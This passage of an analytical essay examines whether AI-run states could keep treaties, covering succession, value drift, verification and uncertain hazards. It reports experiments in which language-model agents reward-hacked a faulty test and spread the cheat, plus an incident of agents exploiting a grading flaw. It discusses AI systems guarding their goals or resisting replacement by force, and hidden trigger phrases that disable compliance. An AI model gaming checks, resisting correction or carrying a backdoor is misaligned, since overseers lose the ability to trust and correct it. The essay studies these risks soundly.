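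Partial knowledge of the past may not be enough to sustain cooperation either. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, shows that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers can see only recent history. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, finds that mild gaps in information rule out payments from one generation to another unless people randomise their choices. Even then, slight random differences in people's preferences are enough to undo the payments.

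The most worrying result comes from *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2009), which models two nations, each with a line of leaders who serve one round apiece. How much a leader cares about later leaders of the same nation serves as the discount factor. In the paper's numerical example, peace is worth 2 to each nation and all-out war −10, and either nation can guarantee itself at least −8 by not waging war. If leaders knew the past perfectly, neither nation would accept a long-run average below −8. But they learn about it only from a predecessor's private message and imperfect public evidence, which permits an equilibrium with all-out war almost all the time.

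Suppose France's leader refuses to fight in a round set aside for war. Germany's leaders remember, and plan to punish France by dominating it in the next period of peace. The French leader passes on a truthful warning, but the successor takes it for an error and is unprepared for the punishment. Because the French leader foresees this, war seems the lesser evil. Everyone understands how terrible the war will be, and the equilibrium exists only because every leader cares enough about the future.

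Even a perfect record left by an AI-run state would not help a successor that distrusted it. In a stylised game, frequent wars are one possible equilibrium, though the same nations could also settle into peace. These wars become impossible when no leader observes the rival's actions directly and everyone has to rely on the same imperfect evidence. That is an argument for a shared log of treaty conduct that both states can check, instead of secret briefings from one AI model to the next.

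### Rulers who do not age and models that soon go out of date

AI systems do not age. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives this as a reason to expect some governments to last. He imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Such a regime would remove the limit that death has so far placed on how long a ruler's values stay in power.

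The record of human dictators suggests that ageing does little to limit how long they rule. A comment on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024), a LessWrong post, summarises an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing, dictators would rule for only about four more years on average, because something else usually removes them first. The exact figure deserves little trust because it comes from a second-hand report of an informal analysis. The general point is plausible, even though Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* reports that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed around 55.

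An average of four extra years could mean that every dictator gained four years, or that 98 in 100 gained nothing and the other two gained two centuries each. The second pattern would matter much more to a neighbour that happened to face one of those two.

The figure also depends on how likely dictators are to lose power for other reasons. Suppose a dictator has a 1.25% chance each year of dying from ageing and a 5% chance of losing power in some other way. His rule would last 16 years on average, or 20 if ageing were abolished. If loyal AI systems cut the other risks to 0.5%, the average would be about 57 years with ageing and 200 without it. Ageing therefore shortens a secure ruler's time in power far more than an insecure one's, so data on human dictators are a poor guide to a ruler protected by AI systems.

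An AI system, unlike an ageing ruler, may be replaced by a better model within months. Whether the replacement matters depends on whom the system serves. If ministers swap one model for another and give it the same aims, their residual weight may be close to 1. But models can behave differently under the same instructions. Those in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* played the same game very differently. The new model may not act as the old one did, so a rival that has learned to trust the old one has little reason to trust its replacement.

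Even small doubts add up when handovers are this frequent. Suppose both states replace their models every six months, each handover has a residual weight of 0.99, and the chance that earlier conduct still counts afterwards is also 0.99. A state's own handovers add 2 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 4 points a year, and its rival's add another 2. The total of 6% exceeds the limit for a temptation of 41, even if punishment begins within a year, but is well below the limit for smaller temptations.

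A state's patience therefore depends heavily on who chooses the next model. A system that governs for its own goals would presumably pick a successor that shared them, which would keep its residual weight high. If its opponents choose, it has the motives of the stubborn conservative, and perhaps a reason to resist replacement by force. If the company that supplies the model chooses, the state's patience depends partly on commercial decisions. A state could make each handover less abrupt by running the old and new models side by side for a while. This would provide the overlap that Kandori's theorem requires, but six months in office is still far too short when punishment takes ten years.

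Finnveden and colleagues' Forethought report describes tools that could make the choice of successor more reliable. An institution could test candidates in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones meant to provoke bad behaviour. It could also restart an unaltered copy of an earlier system and ask it to judge a difficult decision, which no human government can do with its founders. These tools would let the institution reject successors that departed from its aims, provided it had first built a system with the right aims. They would reassure a rival only if the rival could see the results and had reason to believe them.

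### Treaties that bind the next government

MacAskill describes an arrangement that might let two states avoid relying on their successors' patience. Both would build their military and police systems to uphold a treaty, and they would train an AI system to understand the text, with enforcement as its goal. The armed systems would refer unclear cases to this AI and prevent anyone from building forces that did not obey the treaty. The states would occasionally reload the original AI to check that later versions, which had learned from experience, still applied the treaty as intended.

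A new government that disliked the terms would inherit these forces along with the treaty, and they would refuse an order to break it. MacAskill adds that such treaties need not last forever, and that both sides might want them to avoid the waste of war or economic conflict. No such treaty exists, and the argument is about what future technology could permit.

The enforcement would not have to be perfect. Suppose it blocks 90% of attempts to breach, and the other side punishes a blocked attempt as severely as a successful one. In the hard case, the expected gain from an attempt falls from 38 to 3.8, while the punishment still lowers the payoff by 2 in every later round. The discount factor needed for restraint drops from 0.95 to about 0.66, and with a ten-year lag the tolerable hazard rises from 0.51% to 4.2% a year. If enforcement blocks 99% of attempts, the tolerable hazard is about 18%.

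This benefit disappears if failed attempts go unpunished. A state that tries to breach then succeeds one time in ten, and only then does it gain 38 and get punished. Its expected gain and expected loss shrink by the same proportion, so it needs as much patience as before. For failed attempts to be punished, the enforcing systems would have to report every illegal order to the other side, including orders from their own government. Many states would find that harder to accept than the treaty itself.

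Verification is the most demanding requirement. Each state has to know that the system it inspects is the one in use, since its rival could show inspectors an obedient model and run another on its missiles. Each state must also be able to predict how the inspected system will act in new situations. A hidden instruction could switch off compliance when a certain phrase appears, and testers cannot try every phrase. MacAskill claims only that future advances in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, would make it possible in principle to read a system's aims from its weights. Inspectors would still miss any forces that a state had hidden.

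Inspection also carries a risk, because a rival that can examine a system closely enough to trust it can probably find its weaknesses too. The states might avoid this by jointly building a machine that examines each system and reports only whether it complies, but then both would have to trust that machine.

Frequent replacement makes all of this harder because inspectors must check every new version. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of passing inspection with a concealed exception. If both states replace their enforcement systems twice a year, at least one such version will pass in about 4% of years, or once every 25 years on average. The states could instead freeze the approved version, but attackers would then have years to search for its flaws while the weapons around it improved.

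A treaty that no successor can leave is also harder to negotiate. Fearon argues that states hold out for better terms when they expect a deal to last, and this applies especially to a deal that cannot be undone. An expiry date would make bargaining easier, but both sides would then know the treaty's last day. Until the enforcing systems are built and inspected, each government can still break the treaty as it could any other, so the states must be patient enough to keep it during the years of construction.

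## Value drift: when the state survives but its goals change

A government's goals can change even if it keeps its territory, its treaties and the same AI model in charge. Value drift is a change in a decision-maker's goals that its earlier self would not have endorsed. For example, an AI system that governs to keep its citizens safe might build up the army to protect them. After twenty years of planning around the army, it might value military strength for its own sake. It would then see the arms treaty it signed at the start as a bad deal, even though no one had replaced the system or defeated the state.

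Value drift differs from succession because the same system stays in office. It also differs from a factual mistake. A government that breaks a treaty because it wrongly thinks its rival has rearmed still has its old goals, and better satellite photographs would bring it back into compliance. Some changes of goal are welcome. If the system comes to care about foreigners' safety through an argument its earlier self would have accepted, the earlier self has no reason to count the change as a loss.

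In practice, drift can be hard to tell from learning. *AGI and Lock-in*, the Forethought report by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests some signs of drift. One is that an earlier copy of the system, after reading an honest summary of the newer one's reasoning, would be sure that the newer one had broken a rule the earlier copy never wanted broken. Another is that the system's conclusions depend on the order in which it considered the arguments, when by its own standards the order should not matter.

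### What drift adds to the discount rate

Today's government judges a future payoff by its present goals, but a later government will decide how to use it. Let m be the match between the two: the share of the payoff's value, by today's goals, that remains once the later government has put it to its own ends. If m shrinks by a constant proportion d each year, it equals e^(−dt) after t years. Pure time preference r and the total hazard H multiply the payoff in the same way, so over a response lag of L years the discount factor becomes

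δ = e^(−(r + H + d)L).

In the hard case, with a temptation of 41 and a ten-year lag, restraint requires a total rate of at most 0.51% a year. Two states with no pure time preference and a total hazard of 0.3% a year meet that limit. If one of them also expects its goals to drift at 0.3% a year, its rate rises to 0.6% and it breaches. If its goals instead change suddenly, with a yearly hazard v, and payoffs after the change keep a residual weight w, its rate rises by v(1 − w), as it does for a succession.

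The formula assumes that the match fades to nothing, which is often too pessimistic. A government that cares about its citizens' lives would value peace in two hundred years even if it later spent the savings on useless monuments. Suppose half the value of peace survives any change of goals and the other half fades at 1% a year. With a total hazard of 0.2% a year, the weights on all later ten-year rounds add up to about 29, well above the 19 that the hard case requires. If all the value faded at 1% a year, the sum would be only about 8.

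There is some evidence on how fast people and human institutions drift. The essay on donors' spending that gave the 0.5% figure for the end of nations estimates drift among individual donors at roughly 10% a year. It relies on surveys of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money. About 60% of them were still involved after four to five years, and one person's poll of their own contacts found that 45% were still involved after five years. These figures are only a rough measure of changed values, because people also stop giving when they lose a job, and some stop answering surveys.

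For institutions, the essay quotes Philip Trammell, who took a "cursory look" at foundations and similar bodies from the past thousand years. For those that set out to last and had fairly well-defined values, he very tentatively estimated a combined rate of value drift and expropriation (the seizure of an institution's assets) of 0.5% a year. The figure combines the two because it is often unclear centuries later whether an institution lost its purpose or its property. Adding the whole figure to a separate takeover hazard would count some losses twice.

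A state that drifted like an individual donor could not keep even a mildly tempting bargain if punishment took ten years, because the limit in that case is 6.9%. With a one-year lag, it could still resist temptations of 5 and 9. A state that drifted at Trammell's rate would use up nearly the whole limit in the hard case, leaving little room for any other danger. The gap between the two rates suggests that an institution can be much steadier than its members, though institutions that failed early may have left fewer records for Trammell to find.

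### Drift that a government expects, and drift that it does not

A government that expects its goals to change has a reason to use its power before they do. If it breaks an agreement now, it can spend the gain on its current goals, whereas the rewards of restraint will come after its goals have changed. It may also try to limit its own later choices, as an outgoing government may limit its successor's.

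A state can instead spend resources on keeping its goals the same. Suppose a year of peace is worth 1 to a state, the total hazard is 0.5% a year and its goals drift at another 0.5% a year. The whole future of peace is then worth 100 to it, or 200 if it could stop the drift, so it would give up as much as half of every year's payoff to stop it. If the hazard were 5%, stopping the drift would raise the value only from about 18 to 20, and the state would give up at most about 9% of each year's payoff. So a state that expects to fall soon has little reason to guard its goals, and may drift further if it survives.

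Value drift that nobody foresees doesn't change a state's incentives now, but it breaks agreements when it happens. Suppose two states keep a treaty because they estimate their total hazard at 0.3% a year. If one of them also has an unnoticed 2% yearly chance of acquiring goals that lead it to breach, the treaty will last about 43 years on average instead of 333. That state's conduct gives no warning, because it has good reason to comply until its goals change. A rival that notices the danger first may breach before the drift happens.

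Many changes of goal would leave the treaty intact. A state that once wanted forests and now wants cathedrals still needs land, energy and safety, and it still does better when both sides keep the treaty than when both break it. The treaty is in danger when the new goals make the state less patient or lead it to value breaking the treaty for its own sake, as when a government comes to want the disputed province or its rival's humiliation.

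### Would AI systems guard their goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a well-known argument that they would. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, sets it out with the example of a chess-playing robot. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Those actions include changes to its own software, and the system can predict what such changes will do.
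3. A change of goal would redirect everything the system did afterwards. A book-loving system that acquired the goal of burning books would work against its original purpose.
4. The system judges that future by the goal it has now.
5. It will therefore see most changes of goal as very bad outcomes and work to prevent them.

Omohundro adds that such a system would want to state its goals explicitly, because its later versions will also modify themselves and can serve its present goals only if they know exactly what those goals are.

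Premise 4 is open to dispute. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that a system can drop its goal without ever failing to pursue a goal it has. It pursues the old goal until the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. They argue that she can leave the button unpressed without being irrational on either day.

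A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is choosing an action that will prevent one. This reply is persuasive for an agent that judges the whole future by its present goal, so the dispute is about whether AI systems will be agents of that kind. One of the paper's authors grants in the same discussion that they might be, but says this needs a separate argument and does not follow from rationality alone.

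A system that judged each future year by the goals it would have in that year would not discount for drift, so d would drop out of its discount rate. But another commenter in the discussion points out that such a system would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. That would make it a poor treaty partner, because a government that can make itself content with anything has little to fear from punishment.

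Omohundro also names exceptions, one of which matters for treaties. A system in a conflict might add revenge to its goals and show the change to its opponent. Its threats would then be credible, because it would now retaliate even when doing so harmed it. A state could use this to solve a problem from the previous section, where rivals had reason to forgive a breach as soon as the government changed. But the state could not easily forgive an accident either.

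Defeat is another exception. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a defeated system would prefer a change that preserves some of its goals to being destroyed. A victorious state might therefore make rewriting the defeated government's goals a term of peace. The loser would keep its territory and computers, and the future would still partly serve its old goals.

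### The case that goals could be made stable

A system that tries to keep its goals may still fail. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AI could keep its goals, and that this would help make lock-in feasible. Lock-in means that some feature of society, such as its ruling values, becomes very likely to last for a very long time.

Their argument begins with how little writing preserves of what its author thought. Nobody can now find out, for example, how the Bible's writers would have judged a dilemma raised by modern technology. An institution with advanced AI could store whole minds and question them. It could also protect the stored data against decay by keeping several copies and relying on the version most of them share.

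Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. An institution keeps three copies, reads them once a year, accepts the majority and corrects the odd one out. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. Real hardware is far more reliable than this to begin with, and more efficient codes need much less duplication. The same method protects calculations: several machines perform each step, and the most common answer goes on to the next. All of this assumes that errors strike the copies independently.

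A program can change its goals even when its data is stored perfectly and every part works as designed. Finnveden and colleagues raise this as the main doubt about their own argument. A governing system has to learn new facts and habits. If its goals sit in a separate file, learning need not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AI system's values are like that, new experience may occasionally shift them. The meaning of its concepts can also change. For example, a system committed to banning "attacks on satellites" must eventually decide whether the ban covers persuading a satellite's own AI to change sides.

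The proposed remedy gives the least power to the systems that have learned the most. Hard cases go to a restarted copy of the original system, as the previous section described. That copy has had no time to drift, but it knows nothing about the past century, and whoever briefs it could sway its verdict. The institution can therefore start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, let some comment on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. Everyday work goes to systems that the institution often resets to a well-tested state. For jobs that need long experience, such as research, supervisors with less exposure to the subject must approve each result.

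Voting can remove random drift. Suppose nine copies with different experience judge a case, and each independently has a 10% chance that its values have shifted enough to give the wrong answer. The wrong answer wins only if at least five copies give it, and the chance of that is about 0.09%.

All these methods might fail in some cases, such as when an argument reliably changes the goals of every copy exposed to it. A cautious institution could then choose a safe but second-best option and keep its systems away from the argument. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress to prevent new dilemmas.

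Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could remove almost any internal source of drift it wanted to, but they cannot show that they have identified every way goals might drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating completely.

An institution with stable goals can still change its policies. It could resist every source of change except a few it endorsed, such as elections or moral reflection. A treaty partner would still face the risk that voters change their minds, but not the risk that the government's goals drift on their own.

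### Competition, shared errors and stagnation

Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not guarantee stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software can last forever, but people keep altering it, and it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that learning cannot change.

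The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because an AI-run state could regularly restart from an exact copy of its original AI, which no firm can do with its founder. Hanson's point is harder to answer. He notes that software nobody changes tends to stop working as the systems around it change, so an AI government has to keep updating itself, and each update could change its goals.

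Hanson also expects competition to continue. Immortal AI systems could still be rivals, and rivalry tends to spread whatever values help their holders win. *AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this by arguing that if a system can pursue any goal equally well, its goals do not affect whether it wins, so competition stops selecting among them. A system whose only goal is to protect forests would build the same army as one whose goal is to conquer the galaxy. But this reply fails when a system's goals rule out a winning move. For example, a state that values keeping its word will lose ground to one that does not whenever breaking an agreement is advantageous and is not effectively punished.

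Voting cannot remove errors that the copies share. If a persuasive argument has a 1% chance of turning all nine copies at once, the chance of a wrong verdict rises from 0.09% to about 1.1%. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misalignment that agents pick up from what they read might well be correlated across instances of a model. Giving the copies different experience helps only if the effect of the shared influence depends on that experience.

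Stagnation would reduce drift, but it would leave a state vulnerable to rivals that keep developing new technology. Finnveden and colleagues recount that an isolated Japan once suppressed guns almost completely, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A single dominant institution could avoid this problem by stopping the whole world from inventing dangerous things.

Suppose a state that keeps learning has a 0.4% yearly risk of value drift and a 0.1% risk from other hazards, for a total of 0.5% (these numbers are invented). It then forbids its systems to study anything that might change their values. The risk of drift falls to 0.05%, but the state adapts more slowly to new weapons, so the risk from other hazards rises to 0.6%. The total is now 0.65%, and restraint in the hard case fails because of a measure meant to protect the state's commitment to restraint. The state could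 avoid this trade-off if it could freeze its goals and keep learning, which depends on whether an AI system's goals are separate from the rest of its thinking.

### Drift in current AI agents

Experiments have begun to measure drift in language models that act as agents. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model received written instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. In some runs, it then received news stories and emails from stakeholders that encouraged it to pursue profit instead, but never directly ordered a change. The drift score, from 0 to 1, is how much smaller a share of the budget the model put into stocks that suited its goal than it did in runs without this pressure.

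When the instructions stated the profit goal only briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under pressure towards lower emissions, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when the goals were reversed. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every model. Messages that appealed to helpfulness worked better than blunt demands, which suggests how a hostile state might try to shift the goals of a rival's government.

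In another version, the model had to pursue profit for a while to cut emissions later, then return to its main goal, like the government that arms itself for safety's sake. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel. Models drifted more by inaction than by action. They bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A government would drift in the same way if it stopped building emergency weapons when the emergency ended but never dismantled the ones it had.

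Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, the model drifted little in most cases, so length alone did not explain the drift. It drifted more when they replaced its own past responses with nonsense, as if it were copying the pattern of its earlier behaviour. They treat this only as suggestive evidence.

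Newer models resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of the same simulation. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, with the full record of its drift to read. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the direct pressure, adopted the drift and usually added to it. Models that reason before acting did better, but some recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of this test.

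Changing the instructions did not always change the behaviour either. After a model had spent 15 rounds seeking profit, Menon and colleagues rewrote its instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit, but the version of Claude that reasons before acting switched to the new goal. A new ruler who inherited such a system might find it still carrying out the old ruler's policy.

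These results complicate the advice to give each new government a full record of the past. A successor needs the record to know which breaches to punish, but may also learn its predecessor's bad habits from it. An original copy that the institution restarts to judge a hard case faces the same danger, because it has to read some background before it can judge.

Drift can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had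 accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. A state that runs on thousands of agents could breach a treaty in this way without a decision at the top, if one unit exceeded a limit and passed an automatic inspection, and the others then copied it.

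Something similar happened at Google DeepMind without a planted cheater, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A hundred agents were working together on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 in about an hour when one agent found a flaw in the grading system. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure, much as one would expect from Hanson's argument.

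Vaid's results suggest that restarting agents would limit drift better than voting would. Copies of one model that had seen the same accepted cheat nearly all made the same choice, so a vote among them would have endorsed it. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. Short notes apparently passed on much less of the habit than the complete record that Menon and colleagues handed over, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for a firm comparison.

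The choice of model mattered more than any of these safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the check had accepted.

It is also unclear how much of this is value drift. The agents' underlying networks did not change. Vaid suggests that agents took the label "accepted" as permission, which would mean that their view of the rules changed rather than their goals. Or they may simply have found in the record a method that worked. The investment experiments have a related limit because they test goals that a model had just received in its instructions. Goals built in by training may last longer.

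None of these experiments gives a yearly rate of drift. Each round of the investment simulation represents three months, so a 30-round run covers seven and a half simulated years, but the model completes it in a single session. An AI-run government would read and write many thousands of times as much, decide questions far less clear-cut than profit against emissions, and face opponents who had studied its weaknesses for years.

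Even the best test record leaves open a small chance of drift per run, which adds up over many runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs of the goal-switching tests. If the runs were independent, that result rules out a chance of drift much above 1.2% per run, with 95% confidence. At 1% per run, a government would be more likely than not to have drifted after the equivalent of 69 runs, which a busy ministry might finish in a day.

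## Hazards that are unknown, falling or changed by the states' own choices

The limits calculated so far assume that the hazard is known and constant. A young AI-run state would not know its hazard, could reasonably expect it to change, and would alter it by how it treated its rivals.

### When nobody knows the hazard

Suppose two states think the total hazard to their bargain is either 1% or 9% a year, with equal probability. Discounting at the average of 5% would undervalue distant payoffs. A bargain with a known hazard of 5% has an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. This one has a 31% chance, which is the average of 61% (if the hazard is 1%) and 1% (if it is 9%). If the bargain does last fifty years, the hazard was almost certainly the low one.

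The bargain's survival is therefore evidence that its hazard is low. If it lasts 20 years, the states should raise the probability of the low hazard from 50% to 83%, which lowers the expected hazard from 5% to 2.3%. After 50 years, the expected hazard is 1.1%. It falls because the states learn more about which kind of bargain they have, while the actual hazard stays the same.

*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman 1998) proves a general version of this for interest rates. When the right rate is uncertain, one should average the discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible rate. If each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, with each rate weighted by its contribution to the average discount factor at that time. In the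 example, the effective rate falls by about 0.16 percentage points a year at first and about 0.09 points a year after 20 years.

With interest rates, a second, equally plausible method seems to give the opposite answer. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, resolve the conflict in favour of a falling rate, provided people plan their consumption optimally. Hazards don't raise this conflict, because a payoff either arrives or does not, and its chance of arriving is the average of its chances under each possible hazard.

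The biologist Peter Sozou reached the same result for hazards in 1998. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, the paper by Dasgupta and Maskin with the blackbird, describes the model, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* writes out its central step. Let λ be the unknown hazard, and suppose that beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Low hazards are then the most likely, and the density at λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). If the hazard is λ, a payoff at time t arrives with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all possible hazards gives

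∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists find in people's choices about delayed money. A state with no time preference would discount along this curve only because it doesn't know its hazard rate. If its mean estimate of the hazard is 5% a year, its effective discount rate is 5% now, 2.5% after 20 years and 0.8% after a century.

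Doubt about being paid does not seem to explain all of human discounting, though. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between immediate and delayed sums, then to estimate their chance of getting the delayed ones. The estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou had assumed, and students whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. But the amount by which students discounted delayed money because of these doubts did not significantly correlate with their overall discounting. The sample was small and the money was hypothetical. Asking an AI system for both its choices and its estimates would be a simple way to start separating its impatience from its doubts.

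### How long a horizon uncertainty can give

The gamma distribution makes it easy to vary how unsure a state is. Its mean sets the average hazard, and a second number, its shape, sets how tightly beliefs cluster around that mean. A high shape means near certainty, and a shape of 1 is the exponential distribution in Sozou's result. If the mean is m and the shape is a, the chance of lasting t years is

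1 / (1 + mt/a)^a.

Weitzman's *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009) derives a formula for interest rates that reduces to this one when risk aversion is zero. The expected horizon, or average number of years before an ending, is the sum of the chances of surviving to each future year.

| Belief about the hazard (mean 5% a year) | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 5% | 0.7% | 20 years |
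| Gamma distribution, shape 2 | 8% | 40 years |
| Exponential distribution | 17% | Infinite |

The average hazard is the same in every row, but the horizons differ because a hazard of λ gives an expected life of 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Under the exponential distribution, hazards between 0.1% and 1% add about 43 years to the expected horizon. Each further tenfold step down, from 0.1% to 0.01% and so on, adds about 46 years, because hazards ten times less likely allow lives ten times longer. There are infinitely many such steps, so the expected horizon is infinite. Under the shape-2 distribution, near-zero hazards are so much less likely that the later steps add almost nothing.

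The infinite horizon thus depends entirely on how much probability the state gives to hazards close to zero. In the hard case, with a temptation of 41 and a ten-year lag, the state holds back if the weights on all later rounds add up to at least 19. They add up to 1.5 if the hazard is known to be 5%, and to 3.5 under the shape-2 distribution, so the state breaches either way. Under the exponential distribution, the sum is infinite and the state holds back. But if it then rules out any hazard below 0.01% a year, a range it had thought only 0.2% likely, its expected horizon falls to 113 years, the weights add up to about 11, and it breaches. If it rules out only hazards below 0.0001%, the horizon is 205 years and the weights add up to 20, so it holds back.

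No state could settle such a question by experience, because it would survive a century with 99% probability at a hazard of 0.01% a year and with 99.99% probability at 0.0001%. Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, runs into the same difficulty in adding up the harm from climate change at an unknown rate of time preference. The total is infinite, even though rates close to zero are as unlikely as under the shape-2 distribution, because the damage may also grow very large. A cut-off makes the total finite, but it is still very large and depends on where the cut-off is. Similarly, the 40 years in the table would become infinite if each year of peace were worth a fixed amount more than the last.

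A more defensible conclusion is that uncertainty makes a state somewhat more patient than its average hazard suggests. With a one-year lag, for example, a known hazard of 5% gives weights that add up to 19.5, barely enough to resist a temptation of 41. The shape-2 distribution gives 39.5, well above what is needed.

Learning from survival also requires the hazard to stay the same. A state that has survived a hundred years of coups and recessions has learned little about a weapon invented last year. Weitzman notes that if low rates persist for a very long time but not forever, the result holds for the coming centuries but fails over millennia. An AI-run state would start with no record of its own, and if technology changed quickly, its record might go out of date as fast as it grew.

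### Whether patience fades as a date approaches

A hyperbolic discounter may plan to be patient and then change course as the date approaches. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, someone chooses in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April, but wants to postpone it when 1 April arrives. Sozou's model produces a hyperbolic curve, so one might expect it to predict the same change of mind.

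Dasgupta and Maskin point out that it predicts the opposite. By the end of March, two months have passed and the unpleasant task is still there. Congress has not repealed the tax laws, and no relative has taken over the job. The taxpayer should therefore think the task less likely than before to disappear in the next two weeks, and be more determined to avoid the extra hour.

This can help treaties survive. The government run jointly by a patient and an impatient AI system favours a treaty that starts in ten rounds, then breaks it when the time comes. But if the two systems differ only in their estimates of the hazard, a government that survives ten rounds should give less weight to the system that expected an early collapse. It then reaches the starting date more willing to keep the treaty than when it signed. Such disagreement is easy to imagine, since even experts differ widely about discounting.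 *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) surveyed 2,160 economists and found that the spread of their opinions would make society's effective discount rate fall significantly over time, even if they all believed in a constant rate.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain changes of mind differently, by uncertainty about when a payoff will come. In their example, a blackbird can wait at a raspberry bush or at a blackberry bush, where the fruit is better but is expected to ripen later. Either crop might ripen early. As days pass and neither does, the blackberries lose more of their appeal than the raspberries, because more of their value came from the chance that they would ripen early.

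The same could happen to a state choosing between two joint projects with a rival. The small project is worth 10 when finished and is due in ten years, and the large one is worth 12.5 and is due in twenty. The hazard is 5% a year. Judged from the start, each project has a 4% chance of finishing in any given year before its due date. The large project is then worth 7.2 at the start and the small one 6.8. If neither has finished after nine years, the small one is worth 9.5 and the large one 8.9, so a state that can still switch will do so. Its partner might take this for impatience or bad faith, even though the state's goals have not changed.

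### Security that builds on itself

A hazard can also fall because the state actually becomes safer. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this path to indefinite security "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return may therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

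MacAskill describes several ways the hazard could fall. Better forecasting would prevent leaders from losing power by mistake. A regime could design its AI citizens to endorse it, so it would have no rebellions to suppress. New inventions might eventually run out, which would end the upheavals they cause.

Longer spells of security are not enough to let a regime last indefinitely. Suppose the first spell lasts about ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last. If every spell carries a 10% risk of losing power, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten spells, or about 10,000 years, and will certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halves with each spell, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

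Suppose, less optimistically, that a state's hazard starts at 5% a year and halves every 20 years. Over all future time the hazard adds up to 0.05 × 20 / ln 2, or about 1.44, so the chance that the state never falls is e^(−1.44), or about 24%.

| Years | Chance of falling in this period, if still standing at its start | Chance of still standing at its end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 51% | 49% |
| 20–40 | 30% | 34% |
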